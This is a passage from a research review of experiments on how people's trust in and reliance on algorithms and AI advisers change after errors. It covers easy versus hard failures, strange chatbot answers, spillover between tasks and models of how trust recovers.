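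These people were not making the allowance for luck that Einhorn recommended. Noise makes every forecaster less likely to be exactly right, including them, but they seem to have counted it mainly against the algorithm. Diminishing sensitivity may be a matter of taste, but it explains this only if people also hold a belief that could be false, that their own forecasts vary more and so are more likely to be perfect.

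More recent experiments support the idea that people care most about being exactly right. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies. In one, about 250 people imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated on a nine-point scale how happy they would be with errors of different sizes. An error of one petal lowered their rating by 2.30 points compared with a perfect prediction, and each further petal of error lowered it by less than one point.

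A similar study about predicting a die roll found a first step of 5.25 points and almost no change after that. This result is less persuasive because the numbers on a die are little more than labels, and someone who bets on a one loses whether the roll is a two or a six. The flower study is a better test because a guess that is off by one petal is closer than one that is off by five.

A standard algorithm can also look wrong every time to people who want exact answers. In another of Dietvorst's studies, participants saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, then chose one of three models to predict the number on the next flower. Of the 250 participants, 61% chose the model that predicted the most common number, five; 26% chose the one that predicted the median, four; and 13% chose the one that predicted the average, 3.2. Minimising squared error is a standard method for building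 statistical models, and here it gives 3.2. But no flower has 3.2 spotted petals, so that model's predictions would never be exactly right.

Choosing the most common outcome is reasonable if a person wants to be exactly right, as they might when betting on a football score. In two related studies that included a short numeracy test, people who scored higher were more likely to predict near the most common outcomes, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the choice. But a shop manager who orders stock from a forecast loses more money when the error is larger, and an occasional perfect forecast will not usually make up for large errors the rest of the time.

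Some evidence points the other way. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* reports a representative survey from 2021, in which respondents would accept even fewer errors than they thought the algorithms made. It found no sign of diminishing sensitivity, and no relationship between people's willingness to take risks and their acceptance of algorithmic errors. However, the survey was about how often an algorithm is wrong, while Dietvorst and Bharti studied how far off a forecast is. Someone could care little whether a forecast is off by 20 or 22 and still object to every additional wrong decision about a loan.

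The survey is more relevant to whether people excuse errors as bad luck. For some kinds of error, such as overlooking suitable job applicants, respondents would accept fewer from an algorithm than from human experts. If they thought these errors were unavoidable because the world is unpredictable, they should have allowed both the same number.

People may instead be judging the algorithm against a target. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stayed with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst attributes this to people treating human judgement as the default and asking whether the algorithm is good enough to replace it, when they should ask which is better. In a very noisy domain, every forecaster may miss the goal, so people who think this way will keep human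 judgement however poor it is.

### Whether people blame the AI, themselves or chance

A driver who follows an app's advice and arrives late might blame the app, an accident on the road or themselves. Drivers who blame themselves will rely on the app less if they think "I shouldn't have trusted it", but may rely on it as much as before if they think "I should have left earlier".

Few researchers have directly asked people what they blame for an error. Renier and colleagues' participants blamed an algorithm less than a human for the same error, but were less inclined to agree that nothing could be done about it, which suggests that they did not see the algorithm's error as bad luck. However, they were reading about an error that affected someone else, so they had no part in the decision and no reason to blame themselves. Jones and colleagues asked students whether a model that was repeatedly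 wrong was mistaken or trying to mislead them, but not whether it had been unlucky.

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) describes a difference much like the one Lombrozo suggested, in which people blame an AI's error on the system but a human's error on the situation. The paper presents this as background from earlier research, not as its own measurement. None of the studies discussed here asked people who had just followed bad advice to divide the blame among the AI, themselves and chance.

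The second part of the experiment by Herold and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. After the 24 sequences, participants learned how many of their own decisions had been correct. The researchers had arranged for this score to depend largely on chance. Most sequences had occurred several times in the original data, sometimes followed by a success and sometimes by a failure. This let the researchers choose real outcomes that made the most popular answers mostly right for half the participants and mostly wrong for the other half. In the AI and human groups, people given the favourable outcomes got about 16 of 24 right on average, and the others got about eight.

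Everyone then chose whether a final sequence would come from an AI or a human.

| Source of the first 24 sequences | Chose the AI after a poor score | Chose the AI after a good score |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47% | 65% |
| Human | 88% | 75% |
| Dice | 84% | 79% |

A good score made people more likely to stay with the source they had been judging, by 18 percentage points in the AI group (65% against 47% after a poor score) and 13 points in the human group (25% against 12%). The difference between these two effects was not significant, so there is no clear sign that people held a poor score against the AI more than against the human. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the figures are compatible with an effect anywhere from about 10 points smaller to 20 points larger for the AI.

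Herold and colleagues conclude that feedback made little difference to people's choices, but in an additional regression they report, people with good scores were more likely to stay (p < 0.01). People seem to have partly credited the source for good scores and partly blamed it for bad ones, even though the scores measured their own decisions and depended mostly on which outcomes they happened to get. Someone who put the score down to luck would have had no reason to let it affect the choice.

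In the table, about 82% of the dice group, who had seen neither forecaster's results, chose the AI, as did about 82% of the human group. Only 57% of the AI group did. Seeing the AI succeed and fail equally often seems to have put people off it, while seeing a human do the same had no such effect. This resembles the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people avoid a model after watching it err. The difference may be partly an artefact, because so few people in the dice group chose the human that the share could hardly fall much further. Curiosity about the forecaster they had not seen is a less likely explanation, since it should have drawn the human group towards the AI as well.

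In many jobs, people also have to consider how others will judge their decisions. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model in which a worker makes a forecast after seeing an algorithm's, and an observer judges the worker's skill. Highly skilled workers always report their own view. Less skilled workers would be more accurate if they followed the algorithm, but they sometimes override it to look skilled. Their behaviour looks like distrust of the algorithm, even though they know it is more accurate than they are.

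In this model, overrides become more common as the algorithm becomes less certain. Suppose a skilled worker is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the worker's errors are unrelated to the algorithm's. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, the two disagree on 14% of questions. If it is right 60% of the time, they disagree on 41%. Because skilled workers disagree with a less certain algorithm more often, a less skilled worker has more to gain by imitating their disagreement.

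Wanting to look skilled is a rival explanation for why people reject algorithms in noisy domains, and it doesn't require special feelings about near-perfect forecasts. The paper cites evidence that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm when they override its recommendation, which fits the model but would also fit simple overconfidence. Reputation is a less natural explanation for experiments in which nobody important to the participants sees their choices. To test the reputation explanation, an employer could have some workers choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's in private, and others in front of a manager. If workers override the algorithm mainly to look skilled, those choosing in private should follow it more often.

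## Which errors people take as telling

Suppose two navigation apps each underestimate a trip by 20 minutes. The first was wrong because of an accident that happened after the driver set off. The second sent the driver to a street of the same name in the wrong town. The errors are the same size, but the second seems to be stronger evidence that the app is unreliable. Differences like this may partly explain why the experiments described so far produced conflicting results.

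In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that some errors alarm people more than others because of "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. To people who assume this, an AI that fails at something easy looks as if it must be bad at harder things too.

### Why failing an easy task looks so bad

The explanation starts with how people judge other people. A student's chance of answering a problem correctly rises with the student's ability and falls with the problem's difficulty. Exam boards use similar models to turn test answers into scores. In these models, a correct answer to a hard problem is good evidence of a strong student, because weak students rarely manage it, and a wrong answer to an easy problem is good evidence of a weak student, because strong students hardly ever make that mistake.

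Let p be a strong student's chance of solving a problem and q a weak student's. The likelihood ratios for a correct answer, p/q, and for a wrong answer, (1 − p)/(1 − q), must both be larger for harder problems. The paper prints the condition for wrong answers reversed, but its explanation and predictions require the direction given here.

Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 25%. A teacher is 80% sure that a new student is strong. A strong student is only 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 times as likely as a weak one to get an easy problem wrong, so after such an error the teacher's confidence should fall to 29%. For a hard problem the ratio is 0.50/0.75 = 0.67, so confidence should fall only to 73%.

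The result is different for an AI if a good one solves 80% of problems and a poor one 50%, however hard the problems are for people. A good AI is then 0.4 times as likely as a poor one to fail on any problem, so a failure should lower confidence that the AI is good from 80% to 62%. Someone who judges the AI as the teacher judges the student will get this wrong for both easy and hard problems.

| What the person sees | Confidence if they judge the AI like a student | Correct confidence for this AI |
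|---|---|---|
| It fails an easy problem | 29% | 62% |
| It fails a hard problem | 73% | 62% |
| It solves an easy problem | 83% | 86% |
| It solves a hard problem | 89% | 86% |

The same habit leads people to reduce their reliance too much after the AI fails an easy problem and too little after it fails a hard one. Two experimenters who chose different problems could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how people react to errors, even if their participants reasoned the same way.

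People may also project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI as

expected AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). They derive λ from how little the person knows. Someone starts from human difficulty as a first guess and corrects it with whatever impression they have of what AI does well. The vaguer that impression, the higher λ. If the impression has nine times the variance of the first guess, λ is 0.9. On this account, projecting is a reasonable thing for a person to do when they know little about AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux take no stance on whether it is an error.

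### A single failure on a maths test

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test called TIMSS. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty.

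Some participants then predicted how ChatGPT would do on a set of problems, and others predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. The 911 people who judged ChatGPT expected it to solve 80% of the problems on average, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, when its real success rate hardly varied with difficulty. The 222 people who judged a human expected a much steeper fall, from about 85% to 30%.

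In the next step, 809 people judged ChatGPT and 231 judged a human. Each participant predicted whether ChatGPT or the human had solved one hard problem. They then saw a real answer from the same source to a different problem, either very easy or very hard, and predicted again. Their expectations fell further after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose further after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

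After a failure, though, the problem's difficulty had only a small effect on people's expectations of ChatGPT. The published estimates imply that failing an easy problem lowered its expected success by about five points more than failing a hard one, when the two problems were about 68 points apart in difficulty. For a human, the same difference was about 11 points, but the gap between five and 11 could be due to chance. Difficulty mattered more after a success, where solving a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

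The five points may be an underestimate. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people also generalise directly between similar problems. Since everyone was predicting the answer to a hard problem, a failure on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant than a failure on an easy one, which would partly hide the effect of projection. The sample may also have shifted, because people who saw ChatGPT fail were more likely to get a comprehension question wrong, and the researchers replaced anyone who did. Some of those replaced may not have accepted that ChatGPT had failed.

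GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and Dreyfuss and Raux say that its even spread of failures doesn't hold for AI in general. They cite tests from 2023 and 2024 in which newer systems also struggled with some tasks that people find simple and did well at some that people find hard. For example, ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Those systems are now old too, and the tests don't show how far the mismatch persists in the models of late 2026. If AI performance now follows human difficulty more closely, people who project human difficulty onto AI will judge it more accurately than they did in this experiment.

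### Sixty decisions about whom to ask

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who projects fully will not learn where an AI is weak, even after seeing many results. When the AI beats humans at one type of task, this person concludes that it has more ability and expects it to win at the other type too. They end up using it for everything or for nothing. Someone who never uses the AI can continue that way indefinitely, because they see no results that could correct their low opinion of it.

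Their second experiment let people learn from feedback when to use the AI. Humans had solved 78% of a set of "blue" maths problems and 23% of a set of "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either the AI or a random human, and saw whether each was solved. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each colour. The best plan was to use the AI for green and humans for blue, which would solve 14.4 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone.

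The researchers also varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants were given "Morgan", which had a name and a human-like logo and produced its answers as if typing them, while others were given a "black box" with none of these features. Of the 59 people given Morgan, 34% used it for everything, compared with 15% of the 58 given the black box (p = 0.016). More people used the best plan with the black box (73%) than with Morgan (55%; p = 0.046).

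Some people who used the AI for everything were probably just following the results they happened to see. Someone who gave 15 blue problems to the AI and 15 to humans would have about a 17% chance of seeing the AI do better by luck alone. The 15% in the black-box group is close to that figure, so those people may not have been projecting. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 34% who gave Morgan everything.

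The evidence that the black-box presentation improved decisions is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it also reduced the share who used the AI for everything but did not increase the share who chose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which colour was harder for people. They then told the 117 people in the later sample that blue problems were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level.

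The people who gave Morgan every problem kept relying on the algorithm for blue problems, where it failed a third of the time and humans did better, apparently because it had impressed them on the green ones. Projection can therefore help explain why people keep following an AI that has been wrong, as well as why they stop.

### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

Outside mathematics, some wrong answers are stranger than others. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the closest match to a user's question in a stock of questions with human-checked answers and shows the answer to that match, so its mistakes are usually good answers to the wrong question. When one user asked which car seat to buy, it explained where in the car to install one. When another asked nearly the same question, it discussed the best brand of baby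 food.

Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake. The researchers labelled about 2,200 real conversations and looked for pairs in which two users had asked the same thing and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents then rated how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand each question in the same way, and other parents rated how useful each answer was. This left five pairs in which both answers were about equally useless but one was much stranger.

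In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read three good answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more understandable mistakes and half saw the stranger ones. People's estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. At the end, they could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones (p = 0.005).

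Everyone saw mistakes, so these figures show how many more people Dewey lost when its mistakes were strange, not how many it lost by making mistakes at all. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. That difference is also significant (p = 0.045), but it is based on about 15 people in the first group and six in the second.

The comparison is valid only if the strange answers were no less useful than the others. Raux (2024), in *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, registered a plan to collect about 20 usefulness ratings for each answer. With so few ratings, the study could easily miss a real difference of half a point on the five-point scale. But when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for the usefulness ratings, the gap in the choice of link was still more than nine percentage points, and a small undetected difference in usefulness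 seems unlikely to account for all of it.

It is harder to say whether the parents were wrong to react as they did. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake is weaker evidence about Dewey than it would be about a human, because Dewey's measure of similarity differs from a human's. They also point out that users rated most of its answers as very useful. But a better matching system would probably confuse car seats with baby food less often. So a parent who has seen only five answers may reasonably suspect from this mistake that the chatbot is one of the worse ones, even though Dewey happened to be good.

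### Mistakes that anyone can spot

Müller-Trede and colleagues focus on how easily people can see that an answer is wrong. They define a "blatant" mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In the first of their four experiments, participants avoided an algorithm that made such mistakes. Two other experiments compared blatant mistakes with mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot, one using a predictive model in a numerical estimation task and the other a large language model in a reasoning task. In both, blatant mistakes put people off the model more.

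In the same two experiments, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. This supports the view that people judge humans and algorithms alike, here after errors that look like breakdowns. Germann and Merkle's experiment could not test reactions to such errors because it used noisy investment returns. But the similar treatment of humans and algorithms fits poorly with Prahl and Van Swol's hospital experiment, in which one very bad piece of advice reduced reliance on a computer more than on a human. The conference abstract of Müller-Trede and colleagues gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so a moderate difference between the human and the algorithm may have gone unnoticed.

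Their replication, mentioned earlier, also suggested that blatant mistakes cause aversion. A few such mistakes may explain part of the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found after a long run of forecasts. If blatant mistakes cause most of the aversion, people might tolerate an algorithm with a large average error as long as none of its estimates are absurd.

A wrong answer to an easy question is usually easy to spot, but so are some wrong answers to hard questions. Few people can predict how many passengers will leave an airport next year, for example, but everyone can see that a forecast of minus 400 is wrong. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing people impossible answers to hard questions. If projection explains people's reactions, a failure on a hard task should not especially alarm them, so a strong reaction would suggest that they are responding to how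 obvious the mistake is.

Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that giving people more expertise weakened the effect of blatant mistakes. A person who knows little about a subject can check only the obvious answers, so a blatant mistake makes up a large part of their evidence. Experts notice more errors, but they can also check the harder answers and see that the algorithm gets many of them right.

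An automated aid's errors on easy tasks can damage people's trust in it more than its errors on difficult ones. In two experiments that psychologists reported in 2006, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid like those used in aviation and health care. In the first, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. People whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help and where it missed no targets. As a result, they performed worse overall. The second experiment found the same pattern when the aid erred on both easy and difficult trials, and it made little difference whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

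Blatant mistakes are in one respect the least dangerous kind. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food loses a few seconds, whereas a plausible but wrong answer could lead them to buy an unsafe seat. Suppose two assistants are each wrong one time in ten, but users spot and discard nine in ten of the first assistant's mistakes and only one in ten of the second's. Over 100 questions, a user will act on one wrong answer from the first assistant and nine from the second. The first is much safer, but its users will see nine times as many mistakes. People's reactions to known errors therefore depend partly on which errors they were able to find.

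### When distrust carries over to other tasks

People in the 2006 experiments carried their distrust from easy trials to difficult trials of the same task. Many people now use one AI assistant for unrelated tasks, such as correcting grammar and planning a trip, so an error in one task may affect how they use the assistant for another.

Biswas and colleagues ran an experiment with three tasks, in which the assistant was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. Participants carried over some of their belief in the AI from one task to the next. For every ten points higher their belief was at the end of one task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next. A simpler analysis, which did not account for some people being more trusting in general, gave a figure of about four points.

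This effect is modest. If one person finishes the grammar task believing that the assistant is right 40% of the time, and another finishes believing 70%, the first will start the travel task with an estimate about nine points lower. Based on the researchers' estimate of how belief affects delegation, that difference lowers the odds of letting the AI answer by about 16%. If each person's starting belief carries as much weight as ten observations, half of the gap should remain after ten more items, even if both people update correctly.

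Participants did not choose the order of the tasks, so whether the AI had been accurate in the previous task was a matter of chance. That accuracy predicted their starting belief in the next task, but only when the researchers left people's own stated beliefs out of the analysis. However, the inaccurate AI always appeared in the grammar task, so the effect of its errors is hard to separate from the effects of the task's other features.

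Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because they set the three accuracies separately, but their participants didn't know that. A person who sees an unfamiliar assistant fail at grammar has learned something about how good its makers are, and may reasonably expect a little less of it on other tasks. Likewise, someone who has just seen it answer nine out of ten picture questions correctly has some reason to expect it to do well at grammar, though that expectation turns out to be wrong.

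This defence is weaker when people already have good evidence about the task in front of them. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people acted as farmers and predicted how much water two invented crops would need. Before each prediction, they saw the hours of sunshine, temperature and wind speed. They learned that one crop was very sensitive to wind and unaffected by temperature, but had to work out for themselves how the weather affected the other. They first saw how an AI had done on both crops in 20 simulated rounds and ten practice rounds. They then made ten paid predictions for each crop and could let the AI's prediction replace their own.

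The AI made the best possible predictions for the easier crop, whether it was good or poor at the harder one. Its average error on the easier crop was about 3 units, compared with 8 or 9 for the participants, so they should always have used it. They used it for 46% of their easy predictions when it was also good at the harder crop, and for 35% when it was poor at the harder crop. Erlei and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different pattern of random errors and again found a drop of 11 points, from 52% to 41%. Each result is only just significant (p = 0.034 and p = 0.038), but the two agree closely.

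People had seen 30 results for the easy crop, so they had little reason to draw conclusions about it from the other crop. If a starting belief carries as much weight as ten observations, it should make up only a quarter of a person's opinion after 30 more. A nine-point difference like the one in the example above would then shrink to about two points.

In the second comparison, the AI's failures on the harder crop did not significantly change how accurate people thought it was on the easier one. But people found it less reliable and trustworthy in general, and they used it less. A person can apparently have a fair idea of how well an AI does a particular task and still avoid it because of a poor overall impression. Similarly, some participants in the 2015 studies bet against a model they considered more likely to be exactly right.

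Erlei and colleagues also report that when the AI was poor at the easy crop, people could become more willing to use it for the hard one. If people were projecting, and judged the AI as they would a student, its failures on the easy crop should have made them less willing. One possible reason is that they kept the easy crop for themselves and were happier to hand over the one they found difficult, especially as they had already seen the AI predict it well. In the maths experiment, by contrast, people had only one result to judge the AI by.

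How far distrust spreads may also depend on how closely people think two skills are related. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, in which people used a language model's results in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not its knowledge of literature. An error in one task may therefore reduce people's trust in an AI only on tasks they think require the same ability. However, beliefs also carried over between grammar and travel planning, which don't seem closely related.

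### When one system's error counts against others

An error can also affect how people treat unrelated systems. Biswas and colleagues describe two earlier sets of experiments on this. Richardson and colleagues had people work with several algorithms on forecasting and classification tasks, and one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues showed people an AI that behaved harmfully, which made them more distrustful of AI systems in general. People generalised less strongly when a human had behaved harmfully.

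Manoli and colleagues studied moral failures, so their finding may not apply to ordinary mistakes. If it does, comparing how much people trust one algorithm and one human after an error misses how far the distrust spreads to other algorithms or other humans. Someone misled by a financial adviser and someone misled by an investment app might lose equal confidence in that source, but the first might then go to another adviser while the second gives up on investment apps altogether.

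It could be partly sensible to judge one algorithm by another's errors. Two apps may run on the same underlying model or learn from the same data, so a fault in one makes the same fault in the other more likely. This is less true of two human advisers at different banks, who trained separately and have their own habits. Users often can't tell whether two products are related in this way, but someone who knew that two algorithms were unrelated would not have this reason to blame one for the other's errors.

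### How much of the reaction is sound

Whether people over-react to failures on easy tasks depends on how often good and poor AI systems fail at them, which none of these experiments measured. Dreyfuss and Raux showed that one model's failures were almost unrelated to how hard the tasks were for humans. People can use that result to predict where this model will fail, but not to judge whether failing an easy task is a sign of a poor model.

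Suppose a poor AI fails 20% of problems, whether easy or hard, much as ChatGPT did. A better AI fails 2% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones. Someone is 80% sure that they are using the better one. The better AI is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 times as likely as the poor one to fail an easy problem, so seeing such a failure should lower their confidence to 29%. It is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 times as likely to fail a hard problem, so that failure should lower their confidence only to 75%. Failing an easy problem is telling because the better AI rarely does it, even though the poor AI fails easy and hard problems equally often. In this case, people who judge the AI as they would a student come very close to the right answer.

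Researchers could test which case is more realistic by giving the same few hundred problems to 50 AI systems of varying quality. They would tell participants how the systems were chosen, show each participant one problem that one unnamed system had failed, and ask how many of the remaining problems that system had solved. They could then compare the estimates with the systems' real results. If systems that failed an easy problem solved 60% of the rest, and systems that failed a hard one solved 75%, participants would be right to expect a score 15 percentage points lower after an easy failure. Participants who expected a score 30 points lower would be over-correcting, and those who expected the same score in both cases would be ignoring useful evidence.

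Researchers could score people's reactions to strange chatbot answers in the same way, by checking whether chatbots that give them are less useful overall. If the 50 systems also corrected grammar and planned trips, the results would show how well failure at one task predicts performance on another. Comparing systems that share an underlying model with systems that don't would show when people have good reason to trust one system less because of another's mistake. The study would also need a group of human test takers, since people may correctly judge what failing an easy question implies about a student but misjudge what it implies about an AI.

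## Whether reliance recovers with repeated use

Over-reacting to an AI's error does little harm if later successes undo the reaction, but a lot if they don't. If a navigation app is right on 80% of trips and a driver's own guesses are right on 60%, a driver who ignores the app for five trips after an error gets, on average, one fewer correct estimate, while a driver who never goes back to it gets 20 fewer per hundred trips.

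### Ten rounds of flood forecasts

Leffrang and colleagues followed people for nine rounds after a single bad forecast. They recruited 100 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 87. Participants played the manager of a flood-protection organisation, who had to decide how high to stack sandbags beside a river. In each round, they saw a chart of recent water levels, forecast the next turning point, saw an adviser's forecast and gave a final answer. They then learned the true level and lost 50 tokens for every centimetre they were off. Everyone saw the same forecasts from the adviser, but 42 people read that they came from an algorithm and 45 that they came from a human expert.

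The adviser's first forecast was badly wrong, and people who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. The other nine forecasts were good. On average, people gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.40 and the expert's 0.31.

Leffrang and colleagues predicted that reliance on the algorithm would fall further than reliance on the expert after the error, and then recover faster. It did not fall further, but between the second round and the tenth, the weight people gave to advice rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert (p < 0.10). After adjusting for initial expectations, the difference was 0.32 (p < 0.05).

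These results are too imprecise to establish much. The estimated difference in the initial fall is close to zero, but its standard error is 0.137, so the data are compatible with anything from the algorithm losing 0.27 more weight than the expert to the expert losing 0.28 more. A study with this much noise can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.38 or more, which is larger than the average weight people gave to advice in the whole experiment (0.36). Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take roughly 1,200 people.

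The late advantage for the algorithm is similarly uncertain. The adjusted estimate of 0.32 is compatible with a true value from 0.01 to 0.62. It also compares only the second round with the tenth, so an unusual answer in either round has a large effect on the estimate.

It isn't clear that this was a recovery, because the experiment had no comparison group that saw ten good forecasts. Reliance on the algorithm might have risen just as much without the error, as people learned how hard the river was to predict. Leffrang and colleagues had expected people to forget the error and return to their high opinion of algorithms, but participants hadn't initially expected noticeably more of the algorithm than of the expert. The researchers therefore suggest that people may have started out sceptical of the algorithm and come to trust it after seeing its good forecasts.

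There are other possible explanations for why reliance didn't fall after the first round. People weighted the bad forecast before learning it was wrong, but they could compare it with the chart. If it looked implausible, they may have given it little weight already, leaving their reliance little room to fall. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods. If someone is 90% confident in an adviser and treats that average as 34 past observations, one failure should lower their confidence only to about 87%.

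### How many successes make up for a failure

Nine good forecasts may or may not be enough to restore trust, depending on how much more a failure counts than a success. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally:

trust = a / (a + b)

Here, a is the person's accumulated good experience with a system, and b is their accumulated bad experience. Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. If both weights are 1, the formula is the benchmark that Biswas and colleagues used, but in this model a failure can count for more than a success.

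Someone with a = 8 and b = 2 has a trust of 8/10, or 0.8. A failure with a weight of 4 lowers it to 8/14, or 0.57. It then takes 16 successes in a row, each with a weight of 1, to restore trust to 24/30, or 0.8. If the failure also had a weight of 1, trust would fall only to 0.73, and four successes would restore it.

| Weight of a failure | Trust after one failure | Successes in a row needed to restore 0.8 | Where trust settles if the system is right 80% of the time |
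|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 16 | 0.50 |

The last column matters most for recovery. A system that is right 80% of the time has only about a 3% chance of 16 successes in a row, so another failure will almost always arrive before trust is back to 0.8. If r is the share of successes, trust eventually settles at

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

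A person who gives failures four times the weight of successes will therefore end up with a trust of 0.5, however long they use the system. More experience makes their trust steadier but no closer to the system's real success rate.

Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones searched for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. People rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes. Guo and Yang plot the weights without giving averages, so the 4 in the example is illustrative.

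Even a precise estimate wouldn't prove that people over-correct, because a trust rating is not a probability. Someone can know that a drone is right 80% of the time and still rate their trust at 50 out of 100 because a missed threat would be so serious. The model also fits some people badly. Guo and Yang describe some whose trust repeatedly rose and fell, and four who almost always reported very low trust and so had hardly any to lose or recover.

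Other evidence that failures count for more than successes is weaker than it looks. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Yang, Schemanske and Searle asked 75 people to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. On each of 40 trials, people chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and its failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it.

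People who weight failures and successes equally would show the same pattern. In the example above, with both weights at 1, a success raises trust from 0.80 to 0.82 and a failure lowers it to 0.73, a fall four times as large as the rise. When failures are rare, falls must be larger than rises for trust to hold steady. If an aid is right 90% of the time, the average fall must be nine times the average rise.

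In the same experiment, a wrong recommendation reduced people's trust in the aid more when their final answer was also wrong. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. Trust may therefore be harder to regain among people who are good at the task, since most of the aid's correct recommendations only confirm what they already thought.

### Whether it matters when the error comes

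In Guo and Yang's model, the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust. With a failure weight of 4, the person in the example ends at 0.8 whether the failure comes before or after the 16 successes. But along the way, trust falls to 0.57 if the failure comes first and never drops below 0.8 if it comes last. Someone who uses the system only while their trust is above 0.6 would stop using it after the early failure and might never see the 16 successes.

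Some experiments suggest that the order of good and bad results affects trust itself. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes work by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust was hard to rebuild after people had used a poorly performing system, and sometimes fell even while the system was becoming more reliable. A little of this could happen if trust were just a running tally of the system's results. If people expect the system to be right 80% of the time and its accuracy improves from 50% to 70%, their trust should still drift down, because 70% is less than they expected. It is harder to explain with a tally why trust would stay low after a long run of good results.

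The order in which people meet different advisers may also matter. In the investment experiment in *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, participants whose first fund manager was an algorithm were later willing to invest with algorithms at a lower expected return. This result concerns first impressions of a type of adviser, so it doesn't show that an early error reduces reliance for longer than a late one.

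### Players who kept rejecting advice

Rock–Paper–Scissors lets researchers study early errors more closely, because players get dozens of recommendations and see each result immediately. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 88 people played 50 rounds against human opponents with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round, the player chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, then kept the move or switched.

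Players rejected about half of the recommendations that contradicted their first choice, and this share barely changed between the first 25 rounds (49%) and the last 25 (51%). But as the game went on, the gap in rejection rates widened between players who often rejected advice and players who rarely did.

The more losing moves the algorithm recommended in the first 20 rounds, the more often players later rejected its advice (a correlation of 0.31), and the more winning moves it recommended, the less often they did (−0.26). When Gill and colleagues looked at only the first five rounds, the correlation was clear for winning moves (−0.29) but not for losing moves (0.14). This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if people gave up on an algorithm at its first mistakes and ignored what it got right.

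What players had just done predicted their next decision better than the early record did. These are the shares who rejected a contradicting recommendation, by what had happened in the round before:

| Result of the previous round | After accepting the advice | After rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 16% | 79% |
| Draw | 28% | 79% |
| Loss | 37% | 58% |

Even after a loss, players who had rejected the advice were more likely to reject the next recommendation than players who had accepted it. Part of the reason is that some people reject advice more than others. Counting all recommendations, the odds of rejecting advice after a draw were 3.3 times as high for players who had just rejected it as for players who had just accepted it. In a regression that compared each player only with themselves, the ratio was about 1.7, so stable differences between people explain only some of the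 persistence.

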